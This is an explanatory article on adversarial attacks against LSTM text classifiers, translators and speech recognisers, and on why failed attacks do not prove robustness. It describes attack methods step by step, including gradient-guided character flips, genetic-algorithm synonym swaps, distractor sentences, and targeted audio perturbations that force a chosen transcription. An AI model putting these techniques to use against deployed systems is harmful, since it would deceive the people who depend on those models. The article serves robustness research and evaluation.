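# Why failed adversarial attacks do not prove that text and speech models are robust, and what certificates add

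## What does it mean for a text or speech model to be robust?

A model is robust if its answers stay right when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A spam filter should classify a message the same way whether the sender writes "buy" or "purchase", and a dictation program should produce the same sentence whether or not a fan is running in the room. Most research on robustness concerns changes that an adversary chooses, because a model that handles ordinary noise well can still fail on a small change designed to cause an error.

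The simplest models to study are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes a score for each of a fixed number of classes. Its answer, $c(x)$, is the class with the highest score. A classifier for film reviews might have two classes, positive and negative. A speech recogniser is more complicated. For each short slice of sound, it computes a probability for every letter, and a second step turns the whole series of probabilities into a phrase. What counts as a mistake is also less clear, since one wrong letter in a long transcript misleads few readers. For this reason, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) considered only classifiers in *POPQORN*, a method for proving robustness.

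### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within allowed limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes one made from a film review. The original complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and a network with 90% test accuracy rated it negative with 78% confidence. The researchers then changed five words. The three uses of "terrible" became "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The network rated the changed review positive with about 60% confidence, although the text is as hostile as before.

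Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, similarly added a faint computed signal to each of a set of speech recordings, which made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe the result as a phrase they had chosen. On average, the added signal was quieter than the speech by roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

Both examples depend on a judgement about which changes are fair. If the attacker could rewrite the whole review, the model's answer ought to change. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of one input that the attacker may use. For text, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from a list $S(x,i)$ of the words that may stand at position $i$, including the original word, and let the attacker choose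 freely at every position:

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

If an attacker can replace "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies", the phrase "made the best films" has 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Every further word with a substitute multiplies the number. In the collection of film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median review has $10^{31}$ versions and the review with the most has $10^{271}$. The lists of substitutes are built on the assumption that every version keeps the original's true label. This holds only roughly, since "better" is weaker praise than "best", but the sentiment does not flip.

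The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. The difference is large for speech, because an untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser writes "sentense" for "sentence", an error that gains the attacker little.

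A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including all its internal numbers, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, could only submit texts and see the model's predictions and confidence scores. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, because nobody can count on keeping a defence's design secret. This assumption is also safer, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. A model that withstands white-box attackers therefore also withstands black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

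### Measuring the size of a change

A list of substitutes settles the limits for words. For sound, and for the vectors of numbers that stand for words inside a network, the limit is usually a number, and a norm is the rule for computing it. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the changed input and the original. Suppose the input has three numbers and the attacker changes them by $\delta = (2, -1, 2)$. The three common norms give three different sizes:

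- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes: $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} = 3$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest single change: $2$.

The first two are cases of the general formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and the third is its limit as $p$ grows. The norm and a limit $\varepsilon$ define the perturbation set, a "ball" of all inputs $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The choice of norm matters as much as the choice of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the change above is allowed under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but not under the other two. In a recording, an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker alter every instant of the sound slightly, whereas an $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it all in one click.

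Text and speech are sequences of frames, such as words or short slices of audio. Ko and colleagues let an attacker change every frame, each within its own ball of the same radius. They also consider an attacker who can change only one frame, which is closer to swapping a single word.

A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only with its threat model. If a model's designers claim that it withstands $\ell_2$ changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 4 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly, but they defend these limits as a minimum, because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

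### Minimum adversarial distortion and robust accuracy

Two quantities turn these definitions into measurements. The first belongs to a single input. The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on that input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define it in a form that amounts to

$$\Delta_{p,\min}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : c(x+\delta) \neq c(x)\}$$

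Strictly, the formula gives the smallest change that alters the model's answer. If the model classifies the original correctly, any different answer is wrong, so this is also the smallest change that causes an error.

The second quantity, robust accuracy, belongs to a model and a whole set of test inputs. It is the share of those inputs on which the model is right for every member of the perturbation set. For $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and perturbation sets $B(x_1), \dots, B(x_n)$,

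$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : c(\tilde{x}) = y_i \text{ for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x_i)\,\}$$

where $\#$ counts the inputs that meet the condition. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius $\varepsilon$, the two measures fit together: an input counts towards robust accuracy exactly when the model classifies it correctly and its minimum adversarial distortion is greater than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 reviews, and on 40 of those 90 some change within the limit produces an error. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

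Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure because it requires a correct answer for every allowed version of an input, and random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, yet an adversary who searches deliberately may find one. Checking every version is impractical when a review has $10^{31}$ of them. For norm balls, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. In practice, researchers use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change alters the answer, to find a lower bound.

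### How an LSTM reads a sequence

The film-review classifier and DeepSpeech both use long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. These were the standard models for both text and speech when researchers built the first attacks and certificates in those fields. Ko and colleagues list eight earlier attacks on recurrent networks, each of which targeted at least one LSTM. Transformers, which relate all positions of a sequence to one another directly instead of working through them in order, have since replaced LSTMs in most uses. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, now covers transformers in its core volume and LSTMs in chapter 14, among the advanced topics. The definitions above apply to both kinds of model, but much of the early evidence concerns LSTMs, so it matters here how they work.

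An LSTM is a recurrent network. It processes one frame at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes from each new frame and the previous hidden state. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle a sequence of any length. Simple recurrent networks have trouble retaining information over many steps. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network must retain the plural "flights", even though the singular "airline" is closer.

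LSTMs deal with this by adding a second vector, the cell state, as a longer-lasting memory. *Understanding LSTM Networks*, an online tutorial, likens it to a conveyor belt that runs along the whole sequence, with gates that put things on and take things off. In the notation of Ko and colleagues, where $x^{(k)}$ is the frame at step $k$, $a^{(k)}$ the hidden state and $c^{(k)}$ the cell state (not to be confused with the classifier's answer $c(x)$), the six updates are:

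$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Input gate:}\quad & i^{(k)} = \sigma(W^{ix}x^{(k)} + W^{ia}a^{(k-1)} + b^{i})\\
\text{Forget gate:}\quad & f^{(k)} = \sigma(W^{fx}x^{(k)} + W^{fa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{f})\\
\text{Cell gate:}\quad & g^{(k)} = \tanh(W^{gx}x^{(k)} + W^{ga}a^{(k-1)} + b^{g})\\
\text{Output gate:}\quad & o^{(k)} = \sigma(W^{ox}x^{(k)} + W^{oa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{o})\\
\text{Cell state:}\quad & c^{(k)} = f^{(k)} \odot c^{(k-1)} + i^{(k)} \odot g^{(k)}\\
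\text{Hidden state:}\quad & a^{(k)} = o^{(k)} \odot \tanh(c^{(k)})
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ contain the values learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The forget gate sets what fraction of each entry of the old memory is kept. The cell gate computes candidate content, and the input gate sets how much of it is added. The sum of the two is the new memory, or cell state. The output gate multiplies the tanh of the new memory to give the hidden state, which goes to the next step and to the output. For example, if one entry of the memory holds 0.8, and for that entry the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate 0.9, the cell gate −0.6 and the output gate 0.5, then the new memory is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.14, and the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(−0.14),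 or about −0.07.

A network can classify a sequence by computing the class scores from the last hidden state alone. The film-review model instead averages the outputs of all steps, and DeepSpeech produces letter probabilities at every frame. In each design, a change to one early frame alters all four gates at that step, and the cell state and hidden state carry the change into everything that follows. The gates also multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, which is a large part of why proofs about LSTMs are difficult.

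### How words and sounds reach the network

The equations need vectors of numbers, so a text model keeps a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary, and looks up each word it reads. In the film-review model, an embedding has 300 numbers. Training on large amounts of text gives words with similar uses nearby embeddings, but such words can differ in meaning. Alzantot and colleagues therefore had to adjust the embeddings they used to search for substitutes, so that a word's nearest neighbours would be synonyms.

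Text is discrete, while the space of embeddings is continuous. No English word lies a tenth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", but there is a point a tenth of the way between their vectors, and the network can compute scores for that point too. An attacker who works with text has to replace one word with another and cannot move the input gradually towards an error. A ball around a word's embedding consists almost entirely of points that no text can produce, and it may still exclude a synonym whose vector lies too far away.

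Sound is much closer to being continuous than text is. A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that give the air pressure at successive instants. The recordings that Carlini and Wagner attacked have 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so an attacker can make very fine adjustments.

Most recognisers convert the waveform into spectral features before the network receives it. DeepSpeech cuts the sound into 50 frames per second and works out which frequencies each frame contains. According to the online *Speech Recognition Course*, the usual procedure starts with a Fourier transform, which gives the strength and the phase (the timing of the wave) at each frequency. The system drops the phase, takes the logarithm of the strength, and applies mel filtering, which groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them.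 Models that came after LSTMs still use such features. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, takes a log-mel spectrogram as its input, according to *Acoustic features for speech processing* (2026).

An attacker who adds a faint signal to a recording changes the waveform, but the LSTM receives features computed from it. That computation is not linear, so a ball of allowed waveforms does not become a ball of allowed features. Limiting how far the features may move therefore does not directly limit how loud the added signal may be.

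## How were LSTM text models attacked, and what did the attacks show?

Ko and colleagues list eight attacks on recurrent networks, five of them on text models. The film-review attack by Alzantot and colleagues is a sixth attack on text models. These six date from 2016 to 2018, but later text attacks still use their methods. Each attack is a search among changed versions of a text. There are far too many versions to check them all, so the attacks differ mainly in how they choose the few to try.

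### Attacks that follow the gradient

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They had white-box access, so they could compute the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. For a recurrent network, this requires writing out the loop as a chain, with one copy of the network per word, and then applying ordinary calculus.

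The gradient shows whether each of the 128 numbers in a word's embedding should go up or down to make the current class less likely. The replacement had to be a real word, so the researchers searched the model's 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding best matched those directions, ignoring the size of each change. They put that word into the review and repeated the step at other positions until the classification changed.

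The attack changed the model's answer on all 2,000 reviews tested, replacing an average of 9 words out of 71. These figures need some caution because the model had already seen the reviews in training, and nothing kept the replacements close in meaning to the originals. One attack turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but nine unrestricted replacements could easily reverse the meaning of another review, and then the model's new answer would not be a mistake. The search was also crude. It had no rule for choosing which word to replace next, and it ignored how much each replacement changed the model's input, so fewer than nine replacements might often have been enough.

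Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank changes to single characters. Their target sorted news articles into four subjects. It read the text character by character, built a vector for each word, and passed these vectors through two LSTM layers. Each character enters such a model as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per symbol in the alphabet, all 0 except for a 1 at the symbol present. A flip from one letter to another lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer, then the gradient gives an estimate for every flip:

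$$\text{estimated change in loss} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(\text{new letter})}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(\text{old letter})}}$$

Suppose the whole text is the word "bad", the alphabet has only the letters a, b and d, and the gradient has the values below.

| Position | Old letter | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Gradient for d | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
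| 1 | b | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | to a: +0.3; to d: +0.9 |
| 2 | a | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | to b: +0.2; to d: −0.4 |
| 3 | d | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | to a: +0.3; to b: +0.5 |

The largest estimate is +0.9, for changing the first letter to d. But that would produce "dad", and HotFlip rules out flips that create another word in the vocabulary because they are likely to change the meaning. The best remaining flip changes the last letter to b, which gives "bab" and has an estimate of +0.5. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all six estimates. Trying the flips one by one would take six runs here, and 13,800 for a 200-character article with a 70-symbol alphabet.

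These first-order estimates treat the loss as a straight line, although flipping a character is not a slight change. The true loss for "bab" might rise by only 0.1, while "baa", with its estimate of +0.3, might have raised it by 2. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) measured the error by flipping one character in every word of their German test sentences and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the sentences in exactly the right order. That is good enough to guide a search, but the search will sometimes miss the best change.

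One flip is often not enough, so the attacker must combine several. A greedy search makes the best flip, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. It never undoes a flip, so it misses pairs that work well together if neither flip looks best alone. HotFlip's beam search reduces this problem, but doesn't eliminate it, by keeping the ten most promising partial combinations at each step.

By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, the beam search fooled the classifier on 98% of the test set. It also produced wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of a sample of about 760 articles. The greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. When a wrong answer needed only 50% confidence to count, the beam search changed 4.2% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's label from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at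 95%. The changes affected people much less, lowering the median accuracy of crowd workers from 87.5% to 85.7%.

The translation study used a similar network that read characters and had recurrent layers above them, and tested it on about 1,100 sentences in each of French, German and Czech. One well-chosen edit to every word cut the French-to-English score from 37.5 to 5.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. But random edits of the same kinds cut it to 6.9. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that merely breaking such a fragile system is a poor test of an attack, and they set harder goals. To remove a chosen word from a translation, the gradient-guided search needed an average of 1.5 to 1.9 character changes, depending on the language, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. Replacing the word with a specific alternative was much harder. The success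 rate fell more than tenfold when the target was the model's hundredth choice for that word instead of its second.

The researchers also tested a French model trained on random scrambling, keyboard slips and natural typing errors. It scored between 31 and 34 on each of the three kinds of noise. When they added gradient-guided edits to the noisy text, its score fell to 7.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked LSTM models that summarise news or translate English into German. Their method searches all positions at once. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of word $i$, $\delta_i$ for the change to it, and $w$ for the embedding of any real word. The attack looks for changes that minimise

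$$L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \min_{w}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2$$

The first term, $L$, falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The second term penalizes every changed word and drives most of the $\delta_i$ to exactly zero, so only a few words change. The third term keeps the altered embeddings near those of real words. After each gradient step, the method moves every altered embedding to that of the nearest real word.

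Cheng and colleagues set two goals for their attacks. The first was to change the output so that no word matched the original output at the same position. The second was to make the output contain one, two or three randomly chosen keywords. They tested 1,000 news texts from the Gigaword collection, averaging 30 words, and 500 sentences for translation, averaging under 12 words.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translation: success | Words changed |
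|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word in its original place | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Some of these successes are doubtful as adversarial examples. The attack made a summary of a text about food shortages in North Korea include "police arrest" by inserting the words "detectives" and "apprehended" into the text. A summary of the changed text that mentions police and an arrest is arguably correct. The researchers did check whether meaning survived, but only with an automatic sentiment classifier, which gave a different rating to 2.2% of 500 changed texts. This check is weak because most news about famine stays negative even when its meaning changes.

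### Attacks that only ask questions

Black-box attackers have to learn from the model's answers instead. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer a question by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph. They left the original text unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembles the question but is about something else, so the correct answer stays the same. Synonym attacks exploit models that are too sensitive to wording, whereas this attack exploits models that are not sensitive enough to tell the added sentence from one that answers the question.

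The main procedure, AddSent, first changes the question so that a statement answering the new version does not answer the original. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaces "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then uses about 50 grammatical rules to combine the changed question with a ready-made false answer, "Central Park", into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. Finally, the attacker tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the most harmful one.

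A second procedure, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected score the most. This can take thousands of model queries for one question.

Jia and Liang ran both procedures on 1,000 questions. They scored the answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the predicted and correct answers. Four systems built on two LSTM designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, averaged 75.7 on the original paragraphs, 31.3 under AddSent and 6.7 under AddAny. AddSent also worked on twelve systems that they had not used while developing it, and the average for all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People lost only 3.4 points when they read paragraphs with one randomly chosen AddSent sentence.

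Even the low scores may overstate how robust the models are. AddSent tries at most five sentences per question. If it cannot alter the question, or the crowd workers reject every sentence, it returns the original paragraph, and a correct answer still counts towards the model's score. Scores also depend on which model the attack targets. One BiDAF system scored 60.9 on AddAny word strings made to fool a Match-LSTM system, but 2.7 on strings made to fool BiDAF itself.

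Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. Their basic step changes one word of a review:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the adjusted embedding space.
2. List its eight nearest neighbours, leaving out any that are too far away.
3. Use a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words.
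4. Try these on the target and keep the one that most raises the score of the wrong class.

The algorithm creates a first generation of 60 candidates by applying this step to the original review 60 separate times. If any candidate fools the model, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the best candidate unchanged and creates 59 new ones. For each, it picks two parents at random, favoring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the step again. The search runs for at most 20 generations.

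The researchers attacked 1,000 test reviews that their LSTM had classified correctly, changing at most 20% of the words in each. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that only repeated the basic step succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. Both attacks used the same model and substitution rules, so at least 450 of the 480 reviews that withstood the greedy search had an adversarial version that it did not find. The genetic search may also have missed adversarial versions of the remaining 3%, because it considered only four candidates per word and stopped after a fixed number of generations.

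Most of the changed reviews kept their meaning. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of them, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Retraining the model with 1,000 adversarial reviews did not make it more robust on the test set, although it learned to classify those reviews almost perfectly.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, generated whole sentences instead of using lists of substitutes. They trained a generator that turns a latent vector, here a list of 100 numbers, into an English sentence, and an inverter that turns a sentence back into a vector. To attack a sentence, they found its vector, sampled others close to it, turned each one into a sentence, and queried the model. If no answer changed, they widened the range and sampled again. Among the sentences that changed the answer, they kept the one whose vector was closest to the original.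 A faster version started with a wide range and narrowed it.

The search was tested on 1,260 sentences from an entailment task, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The search continues until it succeeds, so the result is an average distance rather than a success rate. The distance was 0.12 for a simple classifier that averages word embeddings, 0.14 for an LSTM, and 0.26 for a TreeLSTM, which follows the sentence's grammatical structure. The method does not guarantee that the new sentence keeps the original meaning. Starting from "The man is walking his dog", the search fooled the LSTM with "The person is walking a dog", but needed "A man is winning a race" to fool the TreeLSTM. In a small pilot study, people judged the sentences made for the LSTM similar to the originals 81% of the time, compared with 58% for the TreeLSTM.

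### Did anyone read a low success rate as robustness?

Cheng and colleagues attacked sequence-to-sequence models that summarise and translate text, and in their abstract they call such models "intrinsically more robust to adversarial attacks" than image classifiers. They argue partly that readers notice a changed word more easily than a slightly altered picture, but this affects whether people detect an attack, not whether the model errs. They also argue that forcing a particular output is harder when there are so many possible outputs. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from one attack method.

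They similarly concluded that transformers have "greater adversarial robustness", because their one-keyword attack had a "17% lower success rate" on one. But they had developed the attack on LSTMs that took whole words as input, and this transformer took pieces of words, so the attack may have suited it less well. Their own results show how much such details can matter. An earlier version of the method, which moved the embeddings freely and looked for the nearest real words only at the end, failed on all 100 Gigaword texts they tried. The finished method succeeded on between 43% and 99.8% of texts from the same collection, depending on the number of keywords.

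Zhao and colleagues state that larger distances "correspond to stronger robustness", and cite as support the higher test accuracy of the models with larger distances. But they acknowledge that their search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. A model's measured distance might be large because the sampling missed a closer example. The TreeLSTM may well be harder to fool than the LSTM, but these measurements cannot prove it.

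In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted their method to replace whole words and tried it on a sentiment classifier that was not an LSTM. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding, and excluded common function words. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. They wrote that such examples are "not abundant, and thus pose less threat", though they mentioned the strict constraints. A few months later, Alzantot and colleagues reached a 97% success rate on longer texts with looser limits. Their result does not directly contradict the 2%, but it suggests that the low figure reflects the constraints at least as much as the model.

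Alzantot and colleagues interpreted their weaker result more carefully. Their genetic attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples against an entailment model that was not an LSTM, and they attributed the lower success rate to sentence length. The sentences they could alter averaged nine words, so a 25% limit on changed words allowed only two changes.

Jia and Liang also retrained a BiDAF system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and used a different set of false answers, the score fell to 39.2, close to the 34.3 of the system without the extra training. They suggested that the model had merely learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

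### Text attacks on newer models

These attacks still work against transformers. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports a 97.9% success rate on film reviews against the transformer BERT with a defence called SHIELD, using adversarial texts transferred from other models. Success rates are lower when queries are limited and the attacker sees only the model's final answer. With 100 queries per text, *PivotAttack* (2026) succeeded on between 12.9% and 51.5% of texts against one of its target models, depending on the dataset. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that gradient-guided swaps in the style of HotFlip can still manipulate search systems, reward models (which score the answers of other models) and generative language models, although the swapped text tends to be nonsensical.

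Irrelevant sentences also still lower accuracy, even when they aren't chosen to do the most harm. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding distracting information to maths problems cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer such models reasoned and the less accurate they became.

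## How were speech models attacked, and what did the attacks show?

The other three attacks that Ko and colleagues list are on speech models. Sound is easier to attack than text in one respect, because an attacker can follow the gradient directly without having to find a real word near the result. But the attacker usually has to deal with the conversion to spectral features, and a loss for the attack to raise or lower is harder to define when the output is a whole transcription.

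### Classifying the speaker's voice

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, attacked classifiers that judge how someone speaks instead of what they say. Some earlier attackers had altered the spectral features and then rebuilt the sound from them, which loses information. Ten people listened to recordings rebuilt this way without any adversarial change and judged only 6% of them natural.

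Gong and Poellabauer therefore changed the waveform itself. Their target, WaveRNN, takes the raw waveform, cuts it into frames of 40 milliseconds, processes each frame with convolutional layers (which detect short local patterns), and passes the results to an LSTM. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every sample of the recording by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss $J$:

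$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The method works because tiny changes add up. Each six-second recording had 96,000 samples. Suppose part of a network multiplies each sample by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. Moving every sample by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the sum would raise it by 0.001 × 0.01 × 96,000 = 0.96. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically shift by about 0.003.

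However, the LSTM made the attack harder, because the gradient for an early sample is a product with one factor for every later step. This product shrinks towards zero when most factors are below 1. In the trained WaveRNN, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so it was almost useless to the attack except near the end of the recording. The researchers therefore trained a second model, WaveCNN, with convolutional layers in place of the LSTM. They computed the changes on WaveCNN, applying the sign method twice, and then tested them on both models.

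| Task | $\varepsilon$ (samples scaled to 0–1) | WaveRNN errors | WaveCNN errors | Errors from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% | 50% |
| Sad or angry | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% | 50% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% | 75% |

In all three tasks, the changes computed on WaveCNN harmed WaveRNN, an LSTM model, more than they harmed WaveCNN itself. WaveRNN's tiny gradients had made it hard to attack directly, but they had not made it robust. Its error rate stayed flat for small $\varepsilon$, then rose abruptly. WaveRNN might really resist small changes, or WaveCNN's gradients might have been a poor guide to its weaknesses. Human listeners identified the emotion in all the attacked recordings they heard and the speaker's gender in 98% of them.

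### Attacking the word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Three mistakes in a 20-word sentence give a rate of 15%. An attacker who wants to raise this rate directly has no useful gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves every word the same, and the rate jumps when a word finally changes.

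The usual substitute is the recogniser's training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each frame, the network can output a letter or a blank. Merging repeated symbols and then removing the blanks gives the phrase, so "aab", two blanks and "b" become "abb". Many series of symbols give the same phrase, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. Raising this loss makes the correct transcript less likely, but doesn't necessarily produce many wrong words.

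Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, designed a loss that stays closer to the error rate. Let $y$ be the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ a wrong one, $g$ the network's score for a transcript, $\ell$ the word error rate, and $\gamma$ a random number from the standard normal distribution. Their loss is

$$\ell_H = P\big[\gamma > g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y})\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y},y)$$

The probability rises smoothly as the wrong transcript's score overtakes the correct one's. For a wrong transcript with an error rate of 40%, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.20 when the two scores are equal. If the wrong transcript leads by 1, the loss is about 0.34, and if it leads by 2, about 0.39. As the lead grows, the loss approaches the error rate of 0.40. Unlike the error rate, the loss has a gradient that an attacker can use.

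Cisse and colleagues attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, with seven LSTM layers and a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They attacked all 2,620 clips in a test set, once with the CTC loss and once with Houdini, under the same limits on the size of the change. At the smallest limit, the CTC attack produced a word error rate of 20%, and Houdini produced one 2.3 times as high. Anyone who had tried only the CTC attack would therefore have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

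In a listening test with about 100 people, participants correctly distinguished the attacked clips from the originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also played some clips to the Google Voice app on a phone, without access to its model. The app transcribed a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The researchers give only a few such examples and no success rate.

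Targeted attacks were less successful. The recogniser's output moved towards a chosen phrase only if that phrase sounded similar to the original, and even then it did not match the phrase exactly. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for vision systems. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe almost any recording as any phrase.

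### Targeted attacks on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner measured the loudness of the added signal $\delta$ in decibels, relative to the recording $x$:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\big(\max_i |\delta_i|\big) - 20\log_{10}\big(\max_i |x_i|\big)$$

This is the $\ell_\infty$ norm relative to the recording's loudest sample, on a logarithmic scale. If that sample is 10,000 and the largest change is 282, the distortion is −31 dB. A more negative number means a quieter change, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten.

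The attack looks for a change that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $t$ is the target phrase, $\tau$ is a limit on loudness, and $c$ sets how much weight the transcription gets. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the target phrase becomes more likely. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient through the whole system, including the conversion to spectral features, and adjusted the entire waveform at once for up to 5,000 steps.

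"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested its attack on the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each. An attack counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB. Each adversarial example took about an hour to generate on one graphics processor.

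The fast gradient sign method, which changes the audio in a single step, could not make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first but stopped falling well before it was low enough to produce the phrase. A researcher who had tried only this method might have thought DeepSpeech safe from targeted attacks.

### The smallest change found

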